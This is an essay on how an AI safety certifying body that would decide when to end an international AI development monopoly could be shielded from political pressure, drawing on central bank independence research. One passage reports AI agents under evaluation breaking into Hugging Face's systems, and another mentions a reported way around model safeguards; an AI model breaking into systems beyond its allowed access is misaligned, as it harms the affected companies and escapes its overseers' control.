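# Insulating an AI safety certifying body from political pressure

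## The decision to end exclusive AI development, and who would press on it

An AI safety certifying body is a proposed institution that would judge when the world could safely end an international monopoly on advanced AI. The monopoly is also a proposal, from some researchers and campaigners who want governments to give one international consortium the sole right to develop AI above an agreed level (exclusivity). Many governments and companies would gain or lose heavily from the body's decision, so they would have strong reasons to pressure it. Insulation means the legal and practical arrangements that deter such pressure. Most of what people know about insulation comes from central banks and other agencies that work at arm's length from ministers.

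### An exclusive consortium: the MAGIC proposal

The Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, is a simple version of this idea. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which has no agreed definition but usually means systems that can outperform people at most economically valuable work. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) describes a single, highly secure facility where leading researchers would have the exclusive right to build advanced AI under an international treaty. Members would outlaw all outside training runs above a set amount of computing power. The paper suggests a limit of 10^24 floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps used to train a model. A companion paper, *Taking control* (Miotti, 2023), uses the same limit and puts it at around the size of ChatGPT.

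Member states would enforce the rules by controlling access to hardware. Almost all AI companies work with cloud-computing providers, so member states would order those providers to refuse oversized runs and would check one another's compliance. They would also withhold AI chips, and the equipment for making them, from states that don't join or that break the rules.

In return, members would share in the facility's discoveries and, later, its profits. The facility would start with narrow scientific systems like AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, and would pass its findings to all members, since sharing a discovery with one more country costs almost nothing. General-purpose systems would come later and generate the profits. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that openness conflicts with security. They propose wide participation in the ban but restricted access to the most advanced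 research, so most members would have to trust the consortium's account of what its systems can do.

In the paper, research moves on to general-purpose systems "if MAGIC's systems are deemed to be sufficiently safe", but the paper never specifies who makes that judgement. The closest it comes is a passage in which MAGIC stops building whenever it lacks proof that a model is safe, which seems to leave the judgement with the builder. The condition also governs only the consortium's own next step, and everyone else stays under the ban either way.

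The paper includes no provision for ending exclusivity. The only later change it predicts for the computing threshold is a reduction, because better algorithms will achieve the same ability with less computing. A lower threshold would bar more people from more work. Hausenloy and colleagues say they leave political feasibility and detailed legal rules aside, so it would be unfair to call the omission an oversight. They may not want exclusivity to end. They hope MAGIC will lay the groundwork for long-term regulation of advanced AI, which is consistent with either temporary or permanent exclusivity.

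Miotti comes closer to specifying who would decide. Innovation would resume once "world leaders and AI experts" have determined that it is safe and beneficial, though elsewhere the decision falls to MAGIC's own researchers and world leaders. MAGIC would set and update the computing threshold, and the signatories would meet at least once a year to discuss changes. MAGIC would therefore help set the limits of its own monopoly, alongside politicians who have a stake in those limits. The paper has no rule for resolving disagreements between the experts and the leaders. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, favour a worldwide halt on frontier AI until "the field" has justified confidence that work can resume without catastrophic risk, perhaps decades later, but a field is not an institution that can formally certify this.

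Neither such a consortium nor a certifying body exists. As of late November 2026, the nearest arrangements are much more limited. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that the United States and China agreed in September to hold a dialogue on advanced AI and to set up a channel for warnings about incidents. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still spoke of the channel as being established, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). The UN General Assembly has created a panel of 40 independent experts, whose first findings appear in the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). Secretary-General António Guterres has asked states to work out, within a year, a framework for AI risks with independent oversight, according to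 Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

### Assessing, certifying and deciding

The phrase "deemed safe" combines three acts that different people could perform: assessing the evidence, certifying that the conditions are met, and making the political decision to end exclusivity.

Assessing the evidence means finding out what AI systems do and how sure anyone can be about it. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI already does some of this. Its first brief covers a summer 2026 incident in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The brief separates what the incident shows from what might happen with more capable agents. It does not predict a severe loss of human control, but it does not treat the uncertainty as reassuring either. A government could read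 the whole brief and still not know whether to permit a given training run, because making that judgment is not part of the panel's job. Many governments would also struggle to check such findings. Mediafax's *„Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi”* cites a UN envoy's figures of about 500 teams able to respond to incidents in high-income countries and six in low-income countries.

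Certifying means checking evidence against a standard set in advance and answering yes or no. Miotti gives the example of nuclear power. By his account, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set the acceptable increase in cancer rates near a reactor at 0.1 per cent in 1986, and anyone who wants to build a reactor must show that it stays under that figure. The engineers who estimate the risk and the officials who rule on the application do different work, even if they work in the same building. AI currently has no such figure. Miotti admits that experts do not know how to show that an advanced system is safe, so a certifying body would start with a harder job than the nuclear regulator's.

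Ending exclusivity is a political decision. Governments would have to repeal or amend a treaty, and they could properly weigh matters that a safety body should not, such as trade, alliances and the ownership of what the consortium has built. A government that accepts the certificate and still votes to keep the monopoly has made a choice that its voters can judge. If it instead pressures the body to withhold the certificate, it can keep the monopoly without anyone having to answer for that choice.

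An episode in June 2026 shows, on a small scale, what can happen when assessment, verdict and order are issued together. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* reports that a US government directive required the AI company Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, after concern about a reported way around their safeguards. Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days. The order raised questions about what evidence supported it and how anyone could review it. A published assessment and a separate certificate would at least make those questions possible to answer.

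### Premature ending and needless extension

A certifying body could be wrong in two ways. Premature ending is the error of certifying that exclusivity may end while ending it is still unsafe. Needless extension is the error of keeping exclusivity in force after it has become safe to end it. Miotti has an early form of the pair in a passage on the computing threshold: with one kind of mistake somebody outside MAGIC may build AGI, and with the other the ban holds up harmless work. (The passage seems to have "low" and "high" the wrong way round, since a low ceiling forbids more.)

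A little arithmetic shows how the errors trade off. Let *p* be the probability, on the evidence, that ending exclusivity now is unsafe. Let *L* be the loss from a premature ending, and *N* the loss from a needless extension that lasts until the next review. On a simple comparison of expected losses, certifying is the better bet when

*p* × *L* < (1 − *p*) × *N*, that is, when *p* < *N* / (*N* + *L*).

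If a premature ending would be 99 times as bad as a needless wait until the next review, the body should certify only when *p*, the probability that ending would be premature, is below 1 per cent. If it would be 9 times as bad, the threshold rises to 10 per cent. Tests on AI systems can inform *p*, but they cannot settle how much worse one loss is than the other, because that depends partly on what people value and on who bears the loss. Someone who wants to change the verdict can therefore put pressure on either the evidence or the standard, and pressure on the standard can pass for a difference of opinion.

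Ending exclusive development too early is hard to undo. Biometric Update notes that developers cannot recall a model's weights, the numbers that define the model, once these leave their control. A certifying body that delays can still approve the change a year later. This is a reason to wait when in doubt, but it may not justify waiting every time.

But waiting can reduce safety as well as lose money. Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that centralised safety research may progress more slowly than research by many groups with different approaches. If better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed for a powerful model, the ban becomes harder to enforce every year, and states outside the arrangement have more and more reason to start secret projects. Extending the monopoly needlessly is also harder to notice than ending it too early, because nobody sees the medicines that were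 never developed, and the people who profit from the monopoly have no motive to look for such losses. Waiting is often the cautious choice, but a body that could never decide otherwise would be no use as a judge.

### Who would press on the verdict

No certifying body has yet come under pressure, so any account of that pressure must extrapolate from what states and firms want now. At least five groups would have a strong interest in the body's decision.

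States outside the consortium would mostly want exclusivity to end. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the US holds about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15 per cent and the EU 5 per cent. It argues that a country without frontier models of its own must either depend on a supplier that can degrade or cut off the service, or do without and fall behind. Under exclusivity, states outside the consortium would face much the same choice, with the consortium as the supplier. The paper proposes a joint project in which middle-sized states pool computing, researchers and data, with no claim to a monopoly. A bloc of excluded states could use this plan as a threat, by announcing that it will start such a project on a given date unless the body certifies first.

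The firms that the ban keeps out of the market would push the same way, usually through a government. A company might offer its home country a large data centre if ministers press for a certificate. Firms also supply some of the measures of capability. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that OpenAI has proposed perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, as a shared benchmark. The proposal may be good, but a body that relied on measures from the firms it ruled on would need some way to check them. Firms would also disagree with one another. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* reports that executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have urged a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to continue at full speed. A firm with a contract to equip the consortium might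 be content for the ban to last.

States that profit from the monopoly would want it extended, such as the country that hosts the facility and any member that sees the results early. Leading states guard their advantages. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that President Trump has made clear that he does not want the United States to share its technological lead with China. Inside a consortium, a large member could tell a smaller one that access to its market depends on how the smaller country's national on the certifying board votes. President Macron of France has already proposed a condition on market access for a different purpose. dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reports his argument that access should depend on agreement to the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security, which 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders have signed.

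Governments facing elections could push for or against certification. Miotti cites polls from 2023 in which 82 per cent of Americans preferred to slow AI development down and 78 per cent of Britons supported a global watchdog. Control AI, the organisation Miotti works for, commissioned the British poll, so that figure needs some caution. Still, a government that believed such numbers would not welcome a certificate in the month before a vote. In a slump, the same government might badly want one for the promise of growth. The pressure would probably come as a telephone call asking the chair to hold the announcement until after polling day or to bring it forward. Such a request is easy to grant because it doesn't change the verdict, but later requests would build on that concession.

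Military rivals are the hardest case. Barnett and Scher describe a scenario in which AI progress stays slow because states threaten to sabotage one another's projects, and may sometimes do so. A consortium would suspend a race between such states, and ending its exclusivity could restart it. A state that expected to win might want a quick certificate. One that expected to lose would want the body to wait, and could warn that it will disable any large data centre a rival opens once the ban lapses. Even if the AI systems were fully controllable, the body's members would know that truthfully certifying them as safe could provoke an attack. Whether they should count that as a safety risk or leave it to the governments depends on what their mandate requires them to assess.

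Much of this pressure is ordinary politics. An excluded state has every right to argue for ending the ban when governments negotiate over it. The problem arises if the state can get the same result more easily by getting the certifying body to change its safety findings.

### Independent agencies

When governments do not trust themselves, or one another, to make a judgement under this sort of pressure, they can delegate it to an independent agency, a public body that elected governments cannot direct day to day. Political scientists also call such a body a "non-majoritarian institution", since voters do not elect its members and a parliamentary majority cannot simply instruct them. The best-known example is a central bank that sets interest rates. Governments still write the agency's statute and can rewrite it if they have the votes, so its independence depends on how much trouble and embarrassment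 interference would cause them. Whether they should delegate this particular judgement is a separate question.

Four devices make interference costly:

- Long fixed terms keep members in office after the government that chose them has gone.
- Removal protection allows a government to dismiss a member only for stated reasons such as misconduct, and so not for an unwelcome verdict.
- Budget autonomy gives the body money that an angry finance ministry cannot cut at the next opportunity.
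- Appointment rules settle who picks the members and from what pool, so that no single government can fill the board with its friends.

All of these address members' dependence on the governments that choose and pay them. They could do much to counter the telephone call before an election, but they offer no direct defence against a rival project abroad or a threat of sabotage.

Legal (*de jure*) independence is the protection that a body's statute or treaty gives it, while actual (*de facto*) independence is how far the body decides without yielding to outside pressure. A board whose members nobody may dismiss can still withhold a report because its chair hopes to become a minister. A panel with hardly any legal protection can speak freely if governments would look foolish for silencing it. Outsiders can judge actual independence only from a body's conduct. A central bank sets interest rates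 several times a year, which gives them a record to study, but a certifying body might give only one verdict that matters, with very little conduct to go on beforehand.

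## Deciding whether the judgement should be delegated

The case for delegating a decision depends on the claim that, on some questions, a government that stays free to choose later will do worse than one that committed itself earlier, even if it is competent and means well. Political pressure alone is not a reason to delegate, because governments make most decisions under pressure and voters expect to be able to apply it. Economists worked out the argument for early commitment in monetary policy, in enough detail to compare it with certification step by step.

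### Time inconsistency

Time inconsistency arises when the policy that is best to promise today stops being the one a government wants to carry out later. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) is the classic account. In an example from the paper, it would be best for everyone if nobody built houses on a flood plain. The government announces that it will not pay for dams there, and if people believed this they would build elsewhere. But they know that once the houses are standing, the government's best choice will be to protect them, so they build and the government pays for the dams.

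In the two-period version of Kydland and Prescott's model, what people do in the first period depends on the policy they expect in the second. A government that plans ahead counts that effect. A government that waits until the second period to pick the best available policy leaves it out, because people have already acted. The two policies are the same only if expectations don't influence people's early decisions, or if those decisions don't affect welfare. Otherwise, the government goes wrong because nothing makes later policymakers consider how the public's forecast of their choices has already changed behaviour. Kydland and Prescott stress that short-sightedness is not the cause, since the government in their model weighs the whole future and wants exactly what society wants.

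Patents pose the same problem. Once an invention exists, society benefits most if everyone can copy it, but inventors who expected that would invent less. Governments therefore fix the length of a patent in advance and do not reconsider it after each invention.

Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, reduce the argument to a few lines of algebra. Inflation is costly, and increasingly so as it rises. But inflation above what people expected brings some benefit, because it raises output for a while and shrinks the real value of government debt. If π is actual inflation and πᵉ is the inflation people expect, the policymaker's loss in a given year is

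loss = (*a*/2) × π² − *b* × (π − πᵉ),

where *a* measures how much inflation hurts and *b* how much a surprise helps.

A policymaker with discretion chooses π after people have formed their expectations, and so treats πᵉ as fixed. The marginal cost of inflation is *a*π and the marginal benefit is *b*, so the policymaker sets π = *b*/*a*, where the two are equal. But people can do this calculation too, so they expect *b*/*a*. The inflation then surprises no one and produces no extra output, and the loss is *b*²/(2*a*). If the policymaker could commit to a rule in advance, expected and actual inflation would have to match. The surprise term would disappear, and the best choice would be zero inflation, with zero loss.

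With *a* = 1 and *b* = 2, discretion gives inflation of 2 and a loss of 2, while commitment gives 0 for both. A policymaker who promised zero inflation, convinced everyone and then set it at 2 would do even better than under commitment, with a loss of 2 − 4 = −2. People see this temptation, so they don't believe the promise, and everyone ends up with the loss of 2.

A policymaker might still keep the promise to protect its reputation. In Barro and Gordon's version, if the government breaks its promise, people expect the discretionary rate the following year and then trust the government again. Breaking a promise of zero inflation gains the government 2 now and costs it 2 next year. Because next year's cost counts for less, the threat of losing trust can hold inflation close to zero but not at zero. If the government values next year's losses at 90 per cent of this year's, the lowest inflation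 rate it will stick to is about 0.1. At 50 per cent, the rate is about 0.67. The threat works only if the policymaker will face the same choice again, and a body with one decisive verdict to give may not.

### Rogoff's conservative central banker

Society can also hand the decision to someone with different preferences. *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (Rogoff, 1985) showed that society may gain by appointing a central banker who puts more weight on stable prices than society does. In the example above, a banker who minds inflation four times as much as the public would act as if *a* were 4 and set inflation at 0.5. People would expect 0.5, and the loss, measured by society's own preferences, would fall from 2 to 0.125.

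Under this arrangement, as Rogoff describes it in *Social Institutions for Overcoming Monetary Policy Credibility Problems* (first given as a conference paper in 1986), the legislature complains once people have signed their contracts for the year, because it sincerely wishes the banker would allow more inflation. It reappoints the banker anyway, because keeping the same person in charge lowers the inflation the public expects next time. Recent data give the theory some support. *The Macroeconomic Consequences of Undermining Central Bank Independence* (Bolhuis, Mano and Thorell, 2026) reports higher inflation under governors whom governments appointed for political reasons.

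A conservative banker responds poorly to shocks. If an unforeseen war raised *b* to 10 for a year, the public would want inflation of 10 that year, but this banker would stop at 2.5. Rogoff concludes that the ideal banker puts a large but finite weight on inflation, because too much weight lets employment swing too widely when shocks are large. A well-chosen inflation target may be a better remedy. *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts* finds that such a target can remove the bias without the extra swings, at least if unemployment does not persist from one period to the next. A well-written mandate could then replace the search for a banker with unusual preferences.

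### An illustrative model of certification

Nobody has estimated the equivalent quantities for AI, so the figures here are invented. Suppose governments review exclusivity every year, and ending it now instead of a year later would bring the world a gain of 10 from wider use and more competition. Ending it now might also allow a disaster that another year's work would have prevented. At an early review, the expected loss from such a disaster is 20. (In the earlier formula for the two errors, 20 is *p* × *L* and 10 is (1 − *p*) × *N*.) The loss exceeds the gain, so exclusivity should continue.

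A government facing an election may count only 40 per cent of the loss, because the disaster would probably fall on its successors or on other countries. It then weighs a loss of 8 against a gain of 10 and ends exclusivity.

Some years later, safety research has cut the expected loss to 4, and ending exclusivity would leave the world 6 better off. But the most influential government now earns 15 a year from the monopoly. Most of that money comes from other countries, so when the payments stop, the government loses 15 but the world as a whole does not. Even if the government counts the danger in full, it weighs a gain of 10 against a loss of 19 (4 + 15) and keeps exclusivity in force.

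| Review | Expected loss from ending now | Net result for the world | Net result as the government counts it | Government's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 20 | 10 − 20 = −10 | 10 − 8 = +2 | End exclusivity |
| Later | 4 | 10 − 4 = +6 | 10 − 4 − 15 = −9 | Keep exclusivity |

Neither mistake depends on the exact numbers. The first government would end exclusivity at any expected loss below 25, although the right threshold is 10. The second would keep the monopoly even if the danger fell to zero.

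This is a conflict of interest rather than time inconsistency, because these two governments do not share the world's aims. Time inconsistency arises from what other states expect. A state that agrees to give up its own AI programme will want to know that the monopoly will end when ending it is safe. The consortium's members can promise this sincerely, but once the other states have dismantled their data centres, the members have what they wanted, and keeping the promise would cost them their income. States that foresee this will refuse to join, or will keep a team and a stock of chips in reserve. Firms that expect governments to give way early will also prepare, like the people on the flood plain, and their preparations will then become an argument for giving way. A judge whom the members could not direct would make the promise more believable, and much of the benefit would come when states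 decide whether to sign.

Rogoff's remedy does not transfer well to certification. A central banker who hates inflation corrects the temptation to inflate too much, but a certifying body would face pressure from both directions. Suppose governments fill the body with people who count the danger three times over. At the early review, they see a loss of 60 and rightly refuse. At the later one, they see a loss of 12 against a gain of 10 and refuse again, which is the same mistake the profiting government makes. They would also react slowly to a shock, such as the discovery that a state outside the treaty has nearly caught up and that waiting has become dangerous. It seems better to put the caution into the standard, where everyone can see and debate it, and to appoint people who will apply the standard as written.

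### Agents and trustees

How much control governments should keep depends on why they are delegating. According to Franchino (2002), Giandomenico Majone, a political scientist who wrote about European Union regulation, distinguished a logic of efficiency from a logic of credibility. A government that wants efficiency needs an agent who saves it time or supplies expertise, and it loses very little by being able to overrule that agent at will. If it wants credibility, it needs something closer to a trustee. Parents who put money in trust for a child cannot take it back, and the trust would be useless if they could. Majone (2001), in *Nonmajoritarian Institutions and the Limits of Democratic Governance*, argues that this fiduciary principle should be central to the governance of independent agencies.

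Trustees still have to follow the terms of the trust. Franchino examined 601 provisions of EU legislation and found, to his surprise, that statutory constraints were generally more closely associated with delegation for credibility than for efficiency. This may be because lawmakers write tighter terms when they cannot give orders afterwards.

Assessing the evidence is mostly work for an agent. Governments can commission the assessment, question it and ask for more. Certifying is work for a trustee, because a certificate that governments could dictate would reassure nobody. Governments should keep the political decision to end exclusivity.

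This division protects better against ending exclusivity too early than against extending it needlessly. If the treaty forbids governments to end exclusivity without a certificate, the body can block a premature ending. But it can do little more than embarrass governments that extend exclusivity needlessly, unless the treaty makes exclusivity lapse some time after a certificate is issued. The treaty would also have to specify whom the body, as trustee, serves. Members of the consortium would probably appoint and pay the body, but states that had given up their own programmes would depend on it at least as much. If the treaty did not name those states as beneficiaries, a member could argue that the body owed them nothing.

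Some economists doubt that a government can create a trustee. Rogoff reports the argument that an independent central bank is a "mere veil", since a government that wanted a different decision would overrule it at once. He answers that repeal takes time, and that some legislators gain from the bank's decision and will use every procedure to stall repeal. A treaty between rival states could be even slower to change, because any state that likes the current verdict could refuse to consent to an amendment. The doubt is harder to dismiss when one state is strong enough to ignore the treaty.

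### Tasks that suit officials and tasks that suit politicians

*Bureaucrats or Politicians?* (Alesina and Tabellini, 2007) compares how hard politicians and senior officials will work. In its model, results depend on ability and effort, but the public sees only the results. Politicians gain nothing by doing better than they need to win. Senior officials want other professionals to think highly of their ability, so they benefit from every improvement in results. Officials therefore have the advantage in tasks where people's ability varies widely, as it often does in technical work. In Britain, for example, the Bank of England sets interest rates to meet an inflation target that ministers choose.

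Certification is technical enough to suit officials, but their motivation depends on whether their peers can tell good work from luck. In Alesina and Tabellini's model, an official's reward for extra effort is proportional to *V*/(*V* + *E*), where *V* is the variance of ability and *E* is the variance of the noise that hides it. A politician's reward is inversely proportional to the square root of *V* + *E*, so it falls more slowly as noise increases. If *V* is 1 and *E* rises from 1 to 9, the ratio for the official falls from 0.5 to 0.1, which cuts the incentive to a fifth, while the politician's incentive falls to a little under half. Alesina and Tabellini do not treat poor monitoring as a reason to prefer politicians, because it weakens both groups' incentives. Even so, if nobody could check a certifying body's work, much of the argument for using officials would no longer hold.

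Alesina and Tabellini also consider tasks that divide something up. If three voters are to share a cake, a politician who needs two votes gives half to each of two voters and none to the third, while an official instructed to be fair gives each a third. Voters who did not know which share they would get might well choose the fair official, but politicians prefer to keep the task because favours help them stay in office. India is one exception. It has an independent commission that distributes revenue among its states by preset criteria, and Alesina and Tabellini cite evidence that its transfers match the goal of equity better than those of a second commission that includes politicians.

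Dividing the consortium's profits would be a task of this kind, so governments would be unlikely to delegate it. Judging whether an AI system is dangerous is a different task, although the answer affects who gets the profits. In the working paper version of the article, also called *Bureaucrats or Politicians?*, Alesina and Tabellini (2004) favour politicians when flexibility is valuable and when good policy means compensating the losers. They favour officials when time inconsistency is a problem and when small, powerful interests have a lot at stake. Ending exclusivity has all four features, which is another reason to separate the safety finding from the political settlement.

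### Tucker's conditions for delegation

Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, is more concerned with whether delegation is legitimate in a democracy. He argues in *Unelected Power* (2018) that expertise is not a sufficient reason to insulate an agency, because experts can advise in public and leave the decision to politicians. He sets out seven conditions that a task should meet before a legislature delegates it, and Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate* reprints them. Certification meets some of the conditions better than others.

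Delegation is justified only if governments would struggle to commit themselves to a settled policy, and the numerical example suggests that they would. But even an independent body may find long-term commitment hard to deliver. *The crisis of long-termism* argues that the EU's independent institutions can no longer claim as easily to serve the long term now that Europe is governing through emergencies. Advanced AI could produce many emergencies too.

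Society's preferences must also be reasonably stable and concern a major social cost. The cost is clear enough, but stability is harder to judge because the 2023 polls Miotti cites covered two countries and cannot show what the world will accept in 10 years.

Lawmakers must be able to specify the goal. They have no standard for AI comparable to the nuclear regulator's limit on cancer risk. Tucker (2020), in *Central Banking and the Rule of Law*, writes that committing to something vague "is hardly commitment at all". If the treaty required the body to certify when AI was "safe", its members would have to decide what "safe" meant, and governments would compete to appoint members who agreed with them.

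Delegation requires that the agency's instruments are likely to work and that there is a community of experts outside it. A certifying body's instruments would be tests and audits, which cannot yet show that an advanced AI system is safe. The outside community would also shrink if only the consortium may build the most advanced systems, because after a decade most of the people who understand them will have worked for it. Governments could reduce this problem by giving outside researchers access to the consortium's models from the beginning.

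The agency must not make big choices about distribution or values, or materially shift political power. Whoever decides to end the monopoly makes a choice of that kind. The certifying body could avoid making that choice only if governments had already set an acceptable level of risk and left the body to judge whether the evidence met it.

Legislators must be able to oversee both the agency's conduct and the system as a whole. The world has no legislature, so national parliaments or a conference of member states would have to do this, often without seeing secret evidence. Tucker calls bank supervision a "trust us" regime because supervisors insist that they cannot publish the condition of individual banks, so legislators can hold them to account only after a bank fails. A certifying body that kept its evidence secret would have the same defect, and its failures could be much worse.

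Finally, society must be able to reward officials with esteem. Tucker thinks this keeps them faithful to a mandate when popularity, or the prospect of another job, tempts them to depart from it. Esteem may work less well across borders, because a member of the body whom other safety researchers admire could be despised as a traitor at home.

Tucker distinguishes between tasks that satisfy his principles, those that could after reform and those that never could. The decision to end exclusivity probably belongs in the last group, and governments should keep it. Certification could qualify for delegation once governments have agreed on a standard that outsiders can check and have given those outsiders access to the evidence. Until then, a panel that publishes its advice would be more honest.

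Delegating too early also causes problems. Tucker thinks the United States went too far with its Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which handles a politically sensitive subject. Money and Banking adds that the bureau's policies and tools were still unsettled. The bureau had almost complete control of its own budget, yet after the 2016 election the president's budget director took over as its acting head and its policy changed sharply.

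### Where the central bank analogy fails

A certifying body might be unable to reverse a bad verdict, because states would start new projects as soon as the ban ended, whereas a central bank that sets interest rates badly can change them at its next meeting. Concern for its reputation also wouldn't deter the body from cheating on its last verdict, because it would have no later verdicts for which it needed to be trusted.

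Only a "yes" from the certifying body would be final. The body would publish its reasons for each annual refusal, so after five refusals outsiders would have a record to examine. Governments could also make the "yes" gradual by raising the computing limit in stages and watching the results of each before starting the next. This works only while mistakes can be repaired, and they could not be once a dangerous model's weights were public. Since concern for its reputation would do little to discipline the body's final verdict, it would have to rely more on legal protection than a central bank does.

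Inflation is also much easier to measure than safety, because statisticians publish a figure that anyone can compare with the target. But some independent agencies already work towards goals that are harder to measure. US law makes the Federal Reserve partly responsible for the resilience of the financial system without saying how resilient it should be. Money and Banking mentions proposals to set a standard, such as a limit on how often a severe crisis should be expected. A treaty could likewise set a maximum probability of catastrophe. Experts would disagree about the actual probability far more than they do about a price index, since such a catastrophe has never happened. But governments would already have decided how much risk to accept, so the experts would be arguing about evidence.

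A certifying body would learn very little from its mistakes, whereas a central bank can learn from regular inflation figures. If the body certified when the chance of disaster was 5 per cent, then 19 times out of 20 nothing would happen and the decision would look wise. If it refused when ending exclusivity was safe, nobody would find out. Certifying too soon would be the only mistake likely to disgrace its members, so those who cared about their reputations would lean towards refusal.

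Outsiders could, however, judge the body on smaller questions. Under Tucker's design rules, an agency should publish data that let others check its forecasts later. Every year the body could predict what new AI systems would be able to do and how many serious incidents would occur, and independent researchers could score the predictions. A poor score would be a reason to distrust the body, though a good one would not prove that it was right about the final question.

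The remaining difficulty is how much money and power the verdict would move from some states to others. A single verdict on exclusivity could permanently change which states control the most capable AI. Monetary policy also redistributes. Tucker describes the power to create money as a latent power of taxation, and surprise inflation helps debtors at creditors' expense. But these effects are by-products of a policy that changes direction over time.

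Governments could reduce the stakes by agreeing on compensation in the treaty, before anyone knows when the verdict will come. In the numerical example, the profiting government is 9 worse off, by its own count, if exclusivity ends at the later review. The countries that would no longer pay it 15 a year could afford to give it 10 for that year. The profiting government would then be 1 better off and have no financial reason to press for a refusal.

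## What central banks and regulators show about legal independence

Central banks offer the best test of whether legal protection from political pressure works, because nearly every country has one, parliaments have changed the laws governing them many times, and statisticians regularly publish inflation figures. On average, inflation has been lower where the law gives the central bank more independence. But the benefit takes years to appear and is much clearer in some countries than in others. Governments that cannot give a central bank orders have also found other ways to influence it.

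### How researchers score a statute

To compare central bank laws, researchers answer a fixed list of questions about each law, score each answer between 0 (least independent) and 1 (most independent), and average the scores. Grilli, Masciandaro and Tabellini published an early index of this kind for industrial countries in 1991. Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti followed in 1992 with 16 questions in four groups: the rules for the governor and board, who sets policy and who prevails in a dispute with the government, the bank's objectives, and the limits on its lending to the government.

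*Trends in central bank independence* (Romelli, 2024) updates a longer index that covers 155 countries from 1923 to 2023. The index has 42 criteria in six equally weighted groups because it also includes the bank's finances and reporting duties.

An average can hide a serious weakness. Suppose a central bank scores 1 in five of the six groups and 0 on lending, so the government can make it print money to finance the budget. Its index is still 5/6, or about 0.83, which is above the average of about 0.75 for advanced economies after 1999. A certifying body would have the same problem if its members had lifetime tenure but its host country could cancel its budget.

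Researchers also disagree about the scores. In *Central Bank Independence and Accountability*, Eijffinger and de Haan find striking differences between indices for some central banks, even though most follow the 1992 model. Their related survey, *Central bank independence* (Eijffinger and de Haan, 2026), reports that Romelli counts 35 reforms since 2016 that increased legal independence and only 7 that reduced it. But Ana Carolina Garriga, who maintains a rival index, finds numerous reductions over the past two decades.

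### The early correlations and the objections to them

Alesina and Summers (1993), in *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance*, compared 16 rich countries and found that those with more independent central banks had lower inflation and no worse growth. This result did much to persuade governments to change their central bank laws. But Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti had already found that legal independence was associated with lower inflation only in industrial countries. In developing countries, how often the central bank's governor changed predicted inflation better.

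A correlation among 16 countries cannot show that the statutes caused the difference. Adam Posen (1995) argued in *Declarations Are Not Enough* that a politically powerful financial sector leads to both low inflation and an independent central bank. Inflation costs lenders money, so they lobby for an independent central bank and also resist inflation directly. A country without such a lobby could copy the statute and gain very little. A certifying body would need supporters of this kind too. The most likely are states that had given up their own AI programmes, although they would defend it only while they expected its verdicts to be fair.

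Mercatus Center's *The Myth of Central Bank Independence* rejects the statistics on this subject. Until the 1990s, Japan's central bank was one of the least independent in the world on paper, yet Japan had stable prices. Defenders of the theory that independence keeps prices stable usually explain this by Japan's political and bureaucratic culture, which is hard to measure and isn't in the statute. The Federal Reserve, by contrast, is less independent in practice than its legal score suggests. The paper concludes that price stability depends on how much a society values it. It argues that researchers should stop trying to measure independence and that governments should ask central banks for transparency and accountability instead.

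These objections vary in strength. Japan shows that a country can do without a strong statute, but one exception does not disprove a relationship that holds on average. Random errors in an index would normally make a real relationship look weaker than it is, so they can't explain why dozens of studies found one. The Mercatus Center makes a stronger objection, that a legal score reveals little about any particular bank. Even so, if researchers stopped measuring independence, outsiders would find it harder to notice a bank losing it.

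### Fifty years of central bank reforms

A better test is to follow each country after it changes its law. *Do central bank reforms lead to more monetary discipline?*, a European Central Bank (ECB) working paper by Jung, Romelli and Farvaque, does this for 155 countries between 1972 and 2023. Its main outcome is excess money growth, the growth of the money supply minus the growth of real output. Over long periods, high excess money growth usually leads to inflation.

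A government may grant its central bank independence because it has already decided to fight inflation, in which case money growth would have fallen anyway. Jung and colleagues use pressure from neighbours to isolate the effect of the law. They estimate how far the level of independence reached by a region's leading central banks pushed other countries in the region to reform. They assume that the neighbours' statutes affect a country's money growth only through its own reform. Posen's objection applies here too, because a whole region can turn against inflation at once. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) has also made such reforms a condition of its loans, which usually come with other demands for restraint.

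Jung and colleagues' headline result is that a one-percentage-point rise in the index reduces excess money growth by 21 per cent after ten years. But when they look only at large reforms, those that raised the index by more than 4.6 percentage points, excess money growth falls by just 2 to 3 per cent. They point out that the headline figure captures a series of reforms in each country, but that seems unlikely to explain so wide a gap. The results would roughly agree if the 21 per cent referred to a move across the whole scale from 0 to 1, since a reform worth 0.1 would then reduce money growth by about 2.1 per cent. The smaller figure is safer to use. The effect takes about ten years to develop fully and is still visible after twenty.

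The effect is significant in democracies but not in autocracies, and it comes mainly from the period before 2001. It is larger where public debt exceeds 90 per cent of national income, where a government has most to gain from printing money. It is weak or absent in countries that already have an inflation target. Jung and colleagues also find signs of a threshold at an index of about 0.75, so further clauses may add little to a statute that is already strong.

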